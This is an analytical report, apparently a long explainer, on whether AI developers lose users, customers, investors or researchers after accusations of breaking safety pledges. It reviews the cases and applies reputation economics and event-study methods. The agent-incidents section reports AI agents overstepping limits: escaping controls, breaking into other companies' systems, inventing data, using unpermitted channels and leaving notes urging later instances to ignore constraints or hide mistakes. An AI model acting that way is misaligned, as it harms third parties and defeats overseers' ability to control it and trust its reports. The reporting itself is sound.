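# What AI developers lose in the market when they are accused of breaking safety pledges: users, customers, investors and researchers

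## The pledges, the alleged breaches and what would count as a consequence

A handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Since 2023 they have made safety pledges, which are public promises about how they will test their models, which safeguards they will add, what they will disclose, how much they will spend on safety research and, in some cases, when they will stop. For most of that time no authority could punish a company for breaking such a promise. Supporters of voluntary pledges hoped that others would do so instead: users could leave, businesses could buy elsewhere, investors could pay less for shares and researchers could quit. Such a loss is a reputational penalty, which is what a firm loses because others trust it less, not counting fines, damages and the cost of repairs.

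Determining whether any AI developer has suffered such a penalty requires knowing what the developers promised and which of them failed to do it, and both are disputed.

### What the developers promised

The first broad set of pledges dates from July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have inside and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behavior ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot safely do, study risks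 to society, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The text has gaps that later mattered. Its commitments about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It sets no deadline for publishing a safety report after a release, and it names nobody to check compliance.

The second set came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain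 how they would stay below them. If they could not, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the document allows their approaches to "evolve" if they publish the changes and the reasons.

Some developers had frameworks before Seoul. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Most consist of if-then rules. For example, if a model reaches a given level of skill at hacking, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before release.

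These frameworks were purely voluntary until January 2026, when a California law, SB 53, began requiring large developers to publish one and follow it. The law lets each company write the rules it must follow, and the penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher sides with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that made several of the accusations below, so the article describes the cases from an accuser's point of view.

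### Breach, revision, missed deadline and incident

Critics tend to use "broken promise" for four different events. A developer breaches a pledge when it fails to do what the pledge requires while the pledge is still in force. It revises a pledge when it openly changes the terms and then acts under the new ones. It misses a deadline when it does what it promised, but late. A safety incident occurs when a model causes harm or escapes its controls, whether or not the developer had made a relevant pledge. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of "promises broken" by AI companies from the campaign group ControlAI, also includes lobbying against a California bill and softened statements about extinction, alongside actual undertakings.

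Incidents, breached pledges and revised pledges can affect a company's reputation for different reasons. A customer who leaves after an incident may think the product is dangerous or badly made, and would have left even if the company had pledged nothing. That loss is not evidence that the market enforces pledges. A breach is evidence about whether the company keeps its word. A revision falls somewhere between the two, because the company has not lied but has shown how long its promise lasted.

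The table lists the main cases through October 2026. An "alleged breach" here is a documented accusation that a developer did not do what its pledge required, whether or not the developer disputes it.

| Date | Developer and pledge | Accusation | Developer's reply | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI: 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 for superintelligence alignment | The team leading the work never received anything close to it | The pledge covers safety work across the company and still stands | Alleged breach |
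| March–August 2025 | Google: reports on significant new models | Gemini 2.5 Pro came out with no model card; a short one followed three weeks later | The release was "experimental"; Google is keeping its commitments | Alleged breach, or lateness |
| May 2025 | xAI: final safety framework by May 10 | The date passed with no framework | Published one in August 2025 | Missed deadline |
| August 2025 | xAI: no release of a model that lies more than half the time on a set test | Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a coding model | Alleged breach |
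| January 2026 | xAI: no pledge squarely on the subject | Grok made sexualized images of real people | Restricted the feature | Incident |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: extra safeguards for models with high cyber capability | GPT-5.3-Codex came out without them | The wording was "ambiguous" and the safeguards were not required | Alleged breach |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: pause if it cannot meet its safety thresholds | Version 3 of its policy dropped the promise | A lone pause makes little sense while rivals press on | Revision |
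| July–October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic: general pledges on testing and risk | Agents acted outside their instructions, sometimes on other people's systems | Both disclosed cases; OpenAI set up a reporting scheme | Incidents |

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (compute is processing power, mostly from specialized chips). It disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to that amount and described leaders routinely refusing its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the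 team, wrote publicly on resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, the team's share was around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. When five US senators asked that summer whether it would honor the pledge, the company said it would, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. The original wording partly supports this reply, because OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general.

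The amount of compute pledged is also hard to pin down. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. It would then have pledged 20 units, to be used by July 2027. If the company's total grew tenfold in the meantime, those 20 units would be 2 percent of it. The pledge also does not require equal installments, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 5 percent a year or almost everything in the final year. The evidence that OpenAI left the team short of compute is strong, but the evidence of a literal breach is weaker because the four years have not run out and OpenAI has not published the figures that would settle the matter.

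### Late papers at Google and xAI

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this release with the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023. Google would have had difficulty arguing that the model fell below the threshold for the White House commitments, because it had advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

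A Google spokesperson defended the timing by telling Fortune on April 2 that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn). The next day a Google product head called the release "experimental", according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI. After a six-page model card appeared in April, Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". A longer report followed in late June. In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

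Whether a company has published its report on time therefore depends on when a model counts as released. The lawmakers asked Google to define release as the moment the public can use the model, which seems the natural reading if the report is meant to warn people about what they are using. But neither the White House nor the Seoul text contains that definition, and a company that publishes late can still say that it has published.

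xAI produced a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself until May 10 to finish it. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported the Midas Project's finding that the company had missed that deadline. The full version appeared in August, three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the one agreed in Seoul. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai also signed at Seoul, but none is among the twelve developers that METR counted as having a framework in December 2025.

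The finished document exposed xAI to a more serious charge. In it, the company pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied on it 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models do. Few of the other cases include a score, a threshold and a release date that an outsider can compare.

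### The cases of early 2026

In January 2026 xAI faced a much larger scandal, after users had Grok turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualized images. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) had already mentioned a report that Grok would undress women in photos on request. The harm was plain, but it is hard to identify a pledge that xAI broke. The company never signed the White House commitments. The Seoul frameworks concern severe risks, and the framework that xAI (2025) updated on December 30 to comply with California's law deals with "significant risks, including catastrophic risks". Any customers or investors who left xAI over the images were responding to the incident, and possibly to the legal trouble that came with it, rather than to a clear breach of a pledge.

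The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is almost entirely about a pledge. OpenAI rated it the first of its models to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered further safeguards against a model deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant for models that combine high cyber risk with the ability to work alone over long periods. OpenAI said that proxy tests and its own experts' judgment had shown no such ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

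Several outside readers, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The timing of OpenAI's clarification weakens its position most. The company published it in the safety report that accompanied the model, so the public learned of the narrower reading only when OpenAI was already relying on it. If OpenAI had amended the framework a month earlier, the change would have been a revision. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

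In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the policy's central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher quotes him. A finding of danger would have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments with competitors "blazing ahead".

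Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight. If a strict promise tempts a company to misjudge its own models, a looser promise honestly kept may be safer. The Seoul text also allows companies to revise their promises, including the promise not to build, if they give public reasons, so the signatories had bound themselves to little. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had written a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53, so the detailed promises were never the ones the law would enforce. Anyone who had chosen Anthropic because it would stop if necessary lost that assurance, even though Anthropic does not appear to have breached its pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

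### The agent incidents

From July 2026 the news was mostly about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. That month OpenAI said its models had escaped their controls and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September outsiders discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and were using it as a message board. OpenAI then set up a voluntary scheme for disclosing such behavior and published six cases, described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In some, models left notes urging their later selves to ignore constraints or conceal mistakes; in others they invented data or passed messages through channels they had no permission to use. More cases followed in October, when Anthropic also disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our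 evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

No developer had promised that its agents would never misbehave, and most of these incidents relate to a pledge only indirectly. An incident could be evidence of a breach if it showed that a model had crossed a threshold in the developer's framework without the required safeguards, or that the developer had skipped an assessment it had promised. The disclosed cases establish neither. The most relevant pledge is the White House commitment on sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", but the commitment was only to "work toward" such sharing among companies and governments. The new scheme lets OpenAI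 withhold cases, so even a future omission might not breach it.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic guide to how companies behave in general than a list of accusations and disclosures. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

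The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The second-lowest average, 34.4 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest, 92.2 percent for marking AI-made content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically.

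These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof of compliance, and there are good reasons not to disclose how they guard model weights. A zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing. A high score also doesn't show that a company kept all its pledges. OpenAI scored highest in the same year that its former staff accused it of withholding compute it had pledged, but that pledge was not among the eight scored. This uncertainty matters for reputation because customers cannot punish failures they cannot see, and the White House commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, included no mechanism for monitoring compliance.

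### What would count as a loss

If an accusation damages a developer, the damage should show up among its users, business customers, investors or researchers. Among users, it would appear as deleted apps, canceled subscriptions or fewer people using the product. Among business customers, the usual measures are adoption share, which is the percentage of businesses in a sample that pay a given developer in a given month, and annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Firms calculate annualized revenue in different ways, so comparisons between them are rough. Among investors, the measures are whether the company raises money and at what valuation, meaning the value of the whole company implied by the price at which its shares last sold. Among researchers, the signs are resignations, the reasons people give for leaving, where they go next, and whether the company has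 trouble replacing them.

Any loss from the accusations is hard to measure because all of these firms were growing very fast anyway. ControlAI's list, which dates from the period of the first accusations, gives OpenAI's reported valuation as $80 billion. Gallagher, writing in 2026 after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, gives $730 billion. The valuation might have risen further without the accusations, and since we can't observe what would have happened, these figures can't show whether the accusations cost OpenAI anything.

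A developer's user count can keep rising after an accusation whether the penalty is trivial or severe. Suppose a developer has 100 million users and grows 10 percent a month, and an accusation cuts its growth to 7 percent. After a month it has 107 million users instead of 110 million, and can truthfully announce a record. If growth then returns to 10 percent, it ends the year with about 305 million users instead of 314 million, a loss of under 3 percent that no outsider would notice. If growth stays at 7 percent, it ends the year with 225 million, 28 percent fewer than it would have had, though its user count has still more than doubled.

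Comparing a developer with its rivals helps, since a boom in demand for AI lifts them all. But users who leave one company often join a rival, so the gap between the two overstates the first company's loss, and by 2026 most of the obvious comparison firms had been accused of something too. Complaints about missing reports or safeguards also arrive when a company releases a new model, and a better model attracts customers in the same weeks that the complaint might drive them away. Other news can make the effect harder to isolate. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same month that OpenAI's Pentagon contract became a public controversy, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 coincided with its further incident reports. The most informative evidence will be a sharp change just after a dated event, particularly where the people who left said why.

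## When fear of a bad reputation can make a firm keep its promises

Fear of losing repeat customers can make a firm keep a promise that no court would enforce. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when this fear is strong enough to keep firms honest about ordinary goods whose quality buyers cannot judge until they have paid. A safety pledge poses a similar problem because subscribers to an AI model cannot see whether its developer ran the tests it promised. The theory only partly applies, however, because a chatbot user may never learn that the developer skipped a safety test, whereas the owner of a bad washing machine eventually notices the defect.

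### Profits worth protecting

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagined a market in which no government enforces promises and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. In this market, buyers who receive poor goods tell everyone else, and the firm that cheated them never again sells anything that buyers must take on trust.

The threat of losing customers is not enough by itself to keep a firm honest. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm earns no extra profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It makes more money by selling a cheap version once at the full price and then leaving the market. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality, so good products disappear.

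Good products survive only if they sell for more than they cost to make. This price premium gives an honest firm a stream of profit that it would lose by cheating. The firm keeps its promise when the present value of that stream (its worth today, with later profits counting for less) exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to protection money paid by customers. Firms compete for it by spending on advertising, expensive signs and other things that would be worthless if customers left. This spending works like a deposit that a firm loses if it cheats.

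A premium also explains why anyone bothers to build a reputation. According to Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, it repays sellers for their investment in becoming trusted. In the working paper that preceded the article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), a new firm must at first sell good products at the price of poor ones, because nobody yet has a reason to believe in it. Once it has proved itself, it can charge

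price = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

where c(q) is the cost of making the promised quality, c(q₀) is the cost of the worst quality the firm could sell, and r is the interest rate over one purchase period.

Suppose that a good product costs $10 to make, the worst version costs $6 and the interest rate is 10 percent. The premium needed to keep the firm honest is then 40 cents. A firm that cuts quality saves $4 once, while an honest firm earns 40 cents in every later period, which is also worth $4 today. But if buyers take five periods to notice the cut, the firm saves $4 in each of those periods, and the premium needed rises to about $2.44. Shapiro shows that the premium also has to rise when buyers change their minds slowly or often miss the defect. He gives safety features as an example of what buyers may fail to detect even after purchase.

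### How large the penalty has to be

Klein and Leffler's buyers always find out, and all of them leave. Real customers may do neither. Allowing for that, a firm that cares only about money will keep a pledge if

p × s × V ≥ G

Here V is the present value of the profit the firm expects if it keeps its good name, and G is what it gains from the breach, such as the extra profit from an earlier release. The chance that outsiders detect the breach and are believed is p, and the share of V that the firm then loses is s. In Klein and Leffler's market p and s both equal 1, so the condition is that V is at least as large as G.

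Suppose a hypothetical developer would gain $2 billion by releasing a model before finishing the tests it had promised. Its future profits are worth $100 billion today, and it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being caught. The threat of a bad reputation deters it only if s, the share of those profits it would lose if caught, is at least 2 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 4 percent.

A 4 percent loss is larger than it may sound because it applies to all future profit. The comparison of possible reactions below assumes that the developer earns a steady $10 billion a year, which is worth $100 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent, and that profit falls in proportion to the number of customers.

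| Customers' reaction | Profit lost if caught | Expected loss at p = 0.5 | Expected loss as a share of the $2 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% leave for one quarter | $25 million | $12.5 million | 0.6% |
| All leave for one quarter | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | 63% |
| 1% leave for good | $1 billion | $500 million | 25% |
| 4% leave for good | $4 billion | $2 billion | 100% |

A loss of 1 percent of customers for one quarter is 160 times too small to deter this developer. Even a boycott by every customer would not deter it if they all came back after three months. The calculation somewhat understates the developer's loss, because many of its costs would stay the same when customers left. If it earned its $10 billion on revenue of $50 billion and could not cut any costs, losing 1 percent of revenue for a quarter would cost $125 million. With an even chance of being caught, the expected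 loss would still be one thirty-second of the gain.

How long customers stay away therefore matters at least as much as how many leave. The theory doesn't provide a realistic value for s, but economists have tried to measure it after financial fraud, pollution and data breaches.

### What the condition needs

**The pledge has to be clear.** If a developer can plausibly deny that it broke its pledge, p falls. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous", and Google called a publicly available model "experimental". A company that drafts its own pledge can lower p in advance by leaving the important terms undefined. Customers' expectations also matter. Klein and Leffler use "contract" to mean the outcome that buyers anticipate, whatever the seller's words. Customers who always assumed that a developer would bend its pledge have no reason to change their opinion of it when it does.

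**Observers must be able to check.** *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI models to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot evaluate. Consumers could react after a failure, but some failures may be catastrophic or irreversible. In practice, journalists and watchdog groups do much of the checking.

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which users can rely on the press. Developers choose between safe products and cheaper unsafe ones. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, pay to follow a careful news outlet, or follow a free one whose advice is random. More profitable strategies spread over time. Safe development spread under a wide range of conditions, but it collapsed when reporting was too inaccurate, or when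 careful reporting or safety itself cost too much.

Their payoffs also determine how many users must follow the careful outlet for safety to be profitable. In the standard setting, a developer gains 0.4 from each user who adopts its product, safety costs it an extra 0.1 per user, and the careful outlet is right 90 percent of the time. A safe developer therefore wins 90 percent of that outlet's readers and an unsafe one wins 10 percent, so safety brings in an extra 0.32 per reader. Other users treat safe and unsafe developers alike, so safety is more profitable only if at least 31 percent of all users follow the careful outlet. If the outlet were right only 75 percent of the time, half of all users would need to follow it.

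**People who care.** Correia da Fonseca and colleagues considered only harm to users, which gives users a selfish reason to avoid unsafe products. Safety pledges are largely about harm to people who neither buy from the company nor invest in it. Askell and colleagues point out that companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because they don't bear the victims' losses. Customers may even benefit from a breach. If a developer skips tests meant to show whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, its customers get a better model sooner, while everyone bears the added risk.

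Customers and employees may care about strangers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected a reputation for safety to help a company attract talent and customers, and cited surveys in which majorities worried about AI and supported safety efforts. But s depends on what people do after a breach, and someone can worry about AI in general without knowing or caring which developer published its safety report late.

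Fear of a bad reputation is more likely to make a firm keep its promises when customers can easily switch to a competitor. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers can turn at once to another seller of the same product. An AI customer may have to rebuild software, retrain staff or accept a weaker model. Other developers may also have poor records, in which case leaving (what the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit") won't get the customer a developer that keeps its word. A company with many products has more to lose, but only if customers hold a lapse in one product against the others, for example if people stopped using Google's search engine because a report on Gemini was late.

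**The firm must value the future.** In the worked example, profits of $10 billion a year are worth $100 billion at an interest rate of 10 percent. A developer desperate for cash might discount the future at 25 percent, which would make the same profits worth only $40 billion and raise the required s from 4 to 10 percent. Klein and Leffler describe an extreme case in which everyone knows when a firm will close. The firm will cheat in its last period because it has no later sales to lose. Since buyers expect this, the firm gains nothing by being honest in the period before, and the same reasoning removes the incentive in every earlier period.

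Fast growth should help a firm keep its promises, since a firm that expects to be much larger has more to protect. Klein and Leffler find that growing firms need a smaller premium to stay honest. But a good reputation can raise G as well as V. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for AI agents that can shed their identities and start again, finds that a stronger reputation attracts more business, which gives an agent more to exploit. If V and G both double, the required s does not change.

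### How a race changes the sums

According to Askell and colleagues, the first company to release a new kind of model may gain a larger market share, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. All of these raise G. In a race, each company's incentives also depend on its rivals' incentives. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others can expect to finish lower, which gives them a reason to cut theirs.

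Racing can also reduce the weight a company puts on V. Reputation works through repeated dealings, and customers need time to discover a breach and react. If progress is so fast that a single advance could decide the competition, they may react too late to matter. Askell and colleagues compare this situation to a game played only once.

In the worked example, suppose a rival is close behind, so an early release is worth $6 billion instead of $2 billion. Suppose also that the developer sees a 50 percent chance that the race will end before its reputation can earn it anything, which cuts V to $50 billion. The required s rises from 4 percent to 24 percent. If G rose above $25 billion, no penalty would be large enough to deter a breach, because a 50 percent chance of losing all $50 billion is an expected loss of only $25 billion.

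In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm that cheats gives up its future profits. In a race between AI developers, however, breaking a pledge may even protect those profits, because a developer that keeps a costly pledge while its rivals do not may lose customers to them. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument is self-serving, but it is sound within Klein and Leffler's theory.

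How much of this applies to AI depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find they often do better. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum level of safety a company can get away with.

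Shapiro's formula shows how a legal minimum can strengthen reputation instead of replacing it. A higher minimum raises c(q₀), so a firm saves less by cheating and needs a smaller premium to stay honest. In the original worked example, if a law ruled out the most profitable half of the breach, G would fall to $1 billion and a loss of 2 percent would be enough to deter the breach. The size of legal penalties also matters. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between users and developers, weak regulatory enforcement lets unsafe development persist or become dominant.

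### When outsiders cannot tell developers apart

So far the calculation has assumed that customers blame the company responsible. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot identify who made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. Suppose a breach would cost a developer 10 percent of its future profit if customers blamed it alone, well above the 4 percent needed to deter the breach. If customers instead blamed five developers of equal size equally, and the total loss stayed the same, the developer would lose only 2 percent and the breach would be profitable. The four developers that did nothing wrong would also lose 2 percent each.

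People do seem to generalize this way about AI. In an experiment with 720 participants, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act by one chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of chatbots in general. But the experiment measured opinions of chatbots, and opinions of the companies that make them may be better informed, particularly among business customers.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) shows how a group can become stuck with a bad name. The model is about people within groups, such as officials in a civil service or workers in a firm, so it applies to competing AI developers only by analogy. Others see part of each person's record and use the group's record to guess the rest. Some people are always honest and some never are, while the rest behave well only if the chance of exposure times the value of being trusted exceeds the gain from cheating. A clean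 record is worth protecting in a trusted group because it earns trust. In a distrusted group, people with clean records are suspected anyway, so those who would behave well only if it paid off cheat, which justifies the suspicion. The same mix of people can end up in either kind of group.

One bad episode can push a group from the good state into the bad one permanently. Newcomers are distrusted because of what their predecessors did, find that honesty isn't worthwhile, and cheat too. A brief crackdown may not reverse this, because the suspicion outlasts it. By analogy, a run of broken pledges could convince customers that no safety framework means much, and a developer that fully followed its own would then gain little by doing so. The starting point also affects the outcome in the media simulations. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million initial mixes of strategies,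 and 38.6 percent of them ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt.

A developer can reduce the effect of its group's reputation by making its own record easier to see, for instance by letting outsiders verify that it ran its tests. In Tirole's model, the group's reputation would not matter if everyone could see each member's record perfectly.

### Penalties that nobody sees

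In Klein and Leffler's model, firms never deceive buyers. Buyers know when cheating would be profitable and refuse to pay for quality in those cases. In all other cases, the threat of losing customers is enough to keep firms honest. Buyers therefore never have to penalize a firm, even though the fear of a penalty is the only thing keeping quality up.

Studies of real breaches have a milder form of the same problem. For example, two developers might each be able to gain $2 billion by breaking a pledge. One sells mainly to cautious customers and expects to lose $5 billion if it does, while the other expects to lose $100 million. Only the second breaks its pledge, so outsiders see the $100 million loss but not the $5 billion loss that the first avoided by keeping its pledge. Recorded penalties come disproportionately from companies that had little to lose, so they understate what other companies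 would lose.

A lack of visible penalties is not evidence that reputation works, either, because there would also be none if nobody cared about the pledges. Breaches that became public are more informative. Where the accusations from 2024 to 2026 are correct, the threat was too weak to deter that company on that occasion. The company may have expected to escape notice. With a 10 percent chance of being caught and a loss of $10 billion if it was, its expected loss would be $1 billion, less than the $2 billion gain. A company that was caught would then visibly suffer. But if customers hear of a breach, believe it and still hardly react, then s itself is small for that company. Evidence that the threat does deter would have to come from pledges that developers kept at real expense when no law required it.

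Deterrence can also weaken once it has succeeded. In the simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, once most developers were behaving safely, users stopped paying for careful reporting and adopted whatever was available. Unsafe developers then multiplied, harming these users, until careful reporting was worth paying for again.

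## What other industries show about reputational penalties

Economists usually measure reputational penalties through share prices. When investors learn that a firm has misbehaved, its share price falls to reflect all the future losses they expect as a result, so a drop over a few days can include the loss of customers who will not leave until much later. In studies of accounting fraud, mis-sold financial products, pollution and stolen data, the penalties range from nothing to roughly a quarter of a firm's value. They tend to be largest when the victims do business with the firm.

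### How an event study works

An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing a share's actual return with the return expected without the news. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used a standard version to study British firms that broke financial rules. For each firm they took an estimation window, a period of ordinary trading that shows how the share normally behaves. Theirs covered 260 trading days and ended two days before the announcement. They then found the line that best fitted the share's daily returns in that window:

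R = a + b × Rm

Here R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return of the whole market. The number b measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and a is its average return on days when the market does not move. Economists call this the market model. The abnormal return on a day near the announcement is the part of the return that the line does not predict:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

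The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. Armour and colleagues relied mainly on three days: the day before the announcement (in case the news had leaked), the day itself and the day after.

Suppose that a is 0.02 percent and b is 1.2, and that the market rises 0.5 percent on the day a regulator announces a fine. The share should have risen 0.62 percent. If it falls 2.38 percent instead, its abnormal return is −3 percent. With abnormal returns of −0.2 percent the day before and −0.8 percent the day after, the cumulative abnormal return is −4 percent. For a firm worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $2 billion. If the fine is $300 million and the firm must also pay $200 million in compensation, the rest is the reputational penalty:

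$2 billion − $0.3 billion − $0.2 billion = $1.5 billion

This is 3 percent of the firm's value. A percentage like this is a rough estimate of s, the share of future profit a firm loses when outsiders catch it breaking its word.

Because the penalty is a remainder, it includes any cost the researchers failed to subtract. For example, a bank that stops mis-selling a product loses the profit from those sales even if nobody thinks worse of it. Armour and colleagues tested for this by comparing misconduct that clearly raised profits with misconduct that did not, such as careless handling of customers' data. The penalties did not differ significantly, which suggests that lost profits from the forbidden activity do not explain the results.

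### False accounts

The largest penalties come from accounting fraud. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities began over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. They measured each firm's losses by subtracting the market's return from the firm's. Because news of a fraud usually came out in stages, they added up the losses on every date when investors learned something. At the first sign of trouble, often the firm's own admission of irregularities, share prices fell an average of 25 percent in one day relative to the market. Over all the dates, the 384 firms with enough data lost an average of 38 percent of their value, and $152.5 billion in total.

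Some of that loss only corrected a price that the false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues give the example of a firm with $100 of assets on its books and shares worth 1.5 times that, or $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, the shares rise to $165, and the extra $15 disappears when the truth comes out, whatever happens to the firm's reputation. To estimate this correction for real firms, the researchers multiplied each firm's largest single-year write-off during the enforcement period by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

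The correction accounted for about 25 percent of the total loss, and fines and shareholder settlements for about 9 percent. The remaining two-thirds, $101.5 billion, was the reputational penalty, about 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined.

That remainder, which Karpoff and colleagues count as lost reputation, includes higher borrowing costs, managers' time and the expense of new controls, as well as lost sales. About half of the 384 firms failed or left the stock exchange during the enforcement period, so many may already have been in trouble. But among the firms that survived, lost reputation made up an even larger share of the loss, 73 percent.

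A firm that falsifies its accounts deceives investors about the figures they use to set its share price, so other kinds of broken promise should not be expected to bring penalties this large. Reputation made up more of the loss at firms that spent money on research and development or owned a lot of intangible assets such as patents, though this finding is only weakly significant. Such firms, which include AI developers, depend heavily on promises that are hard to write into a contract.

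### Customers and strangers in British finance

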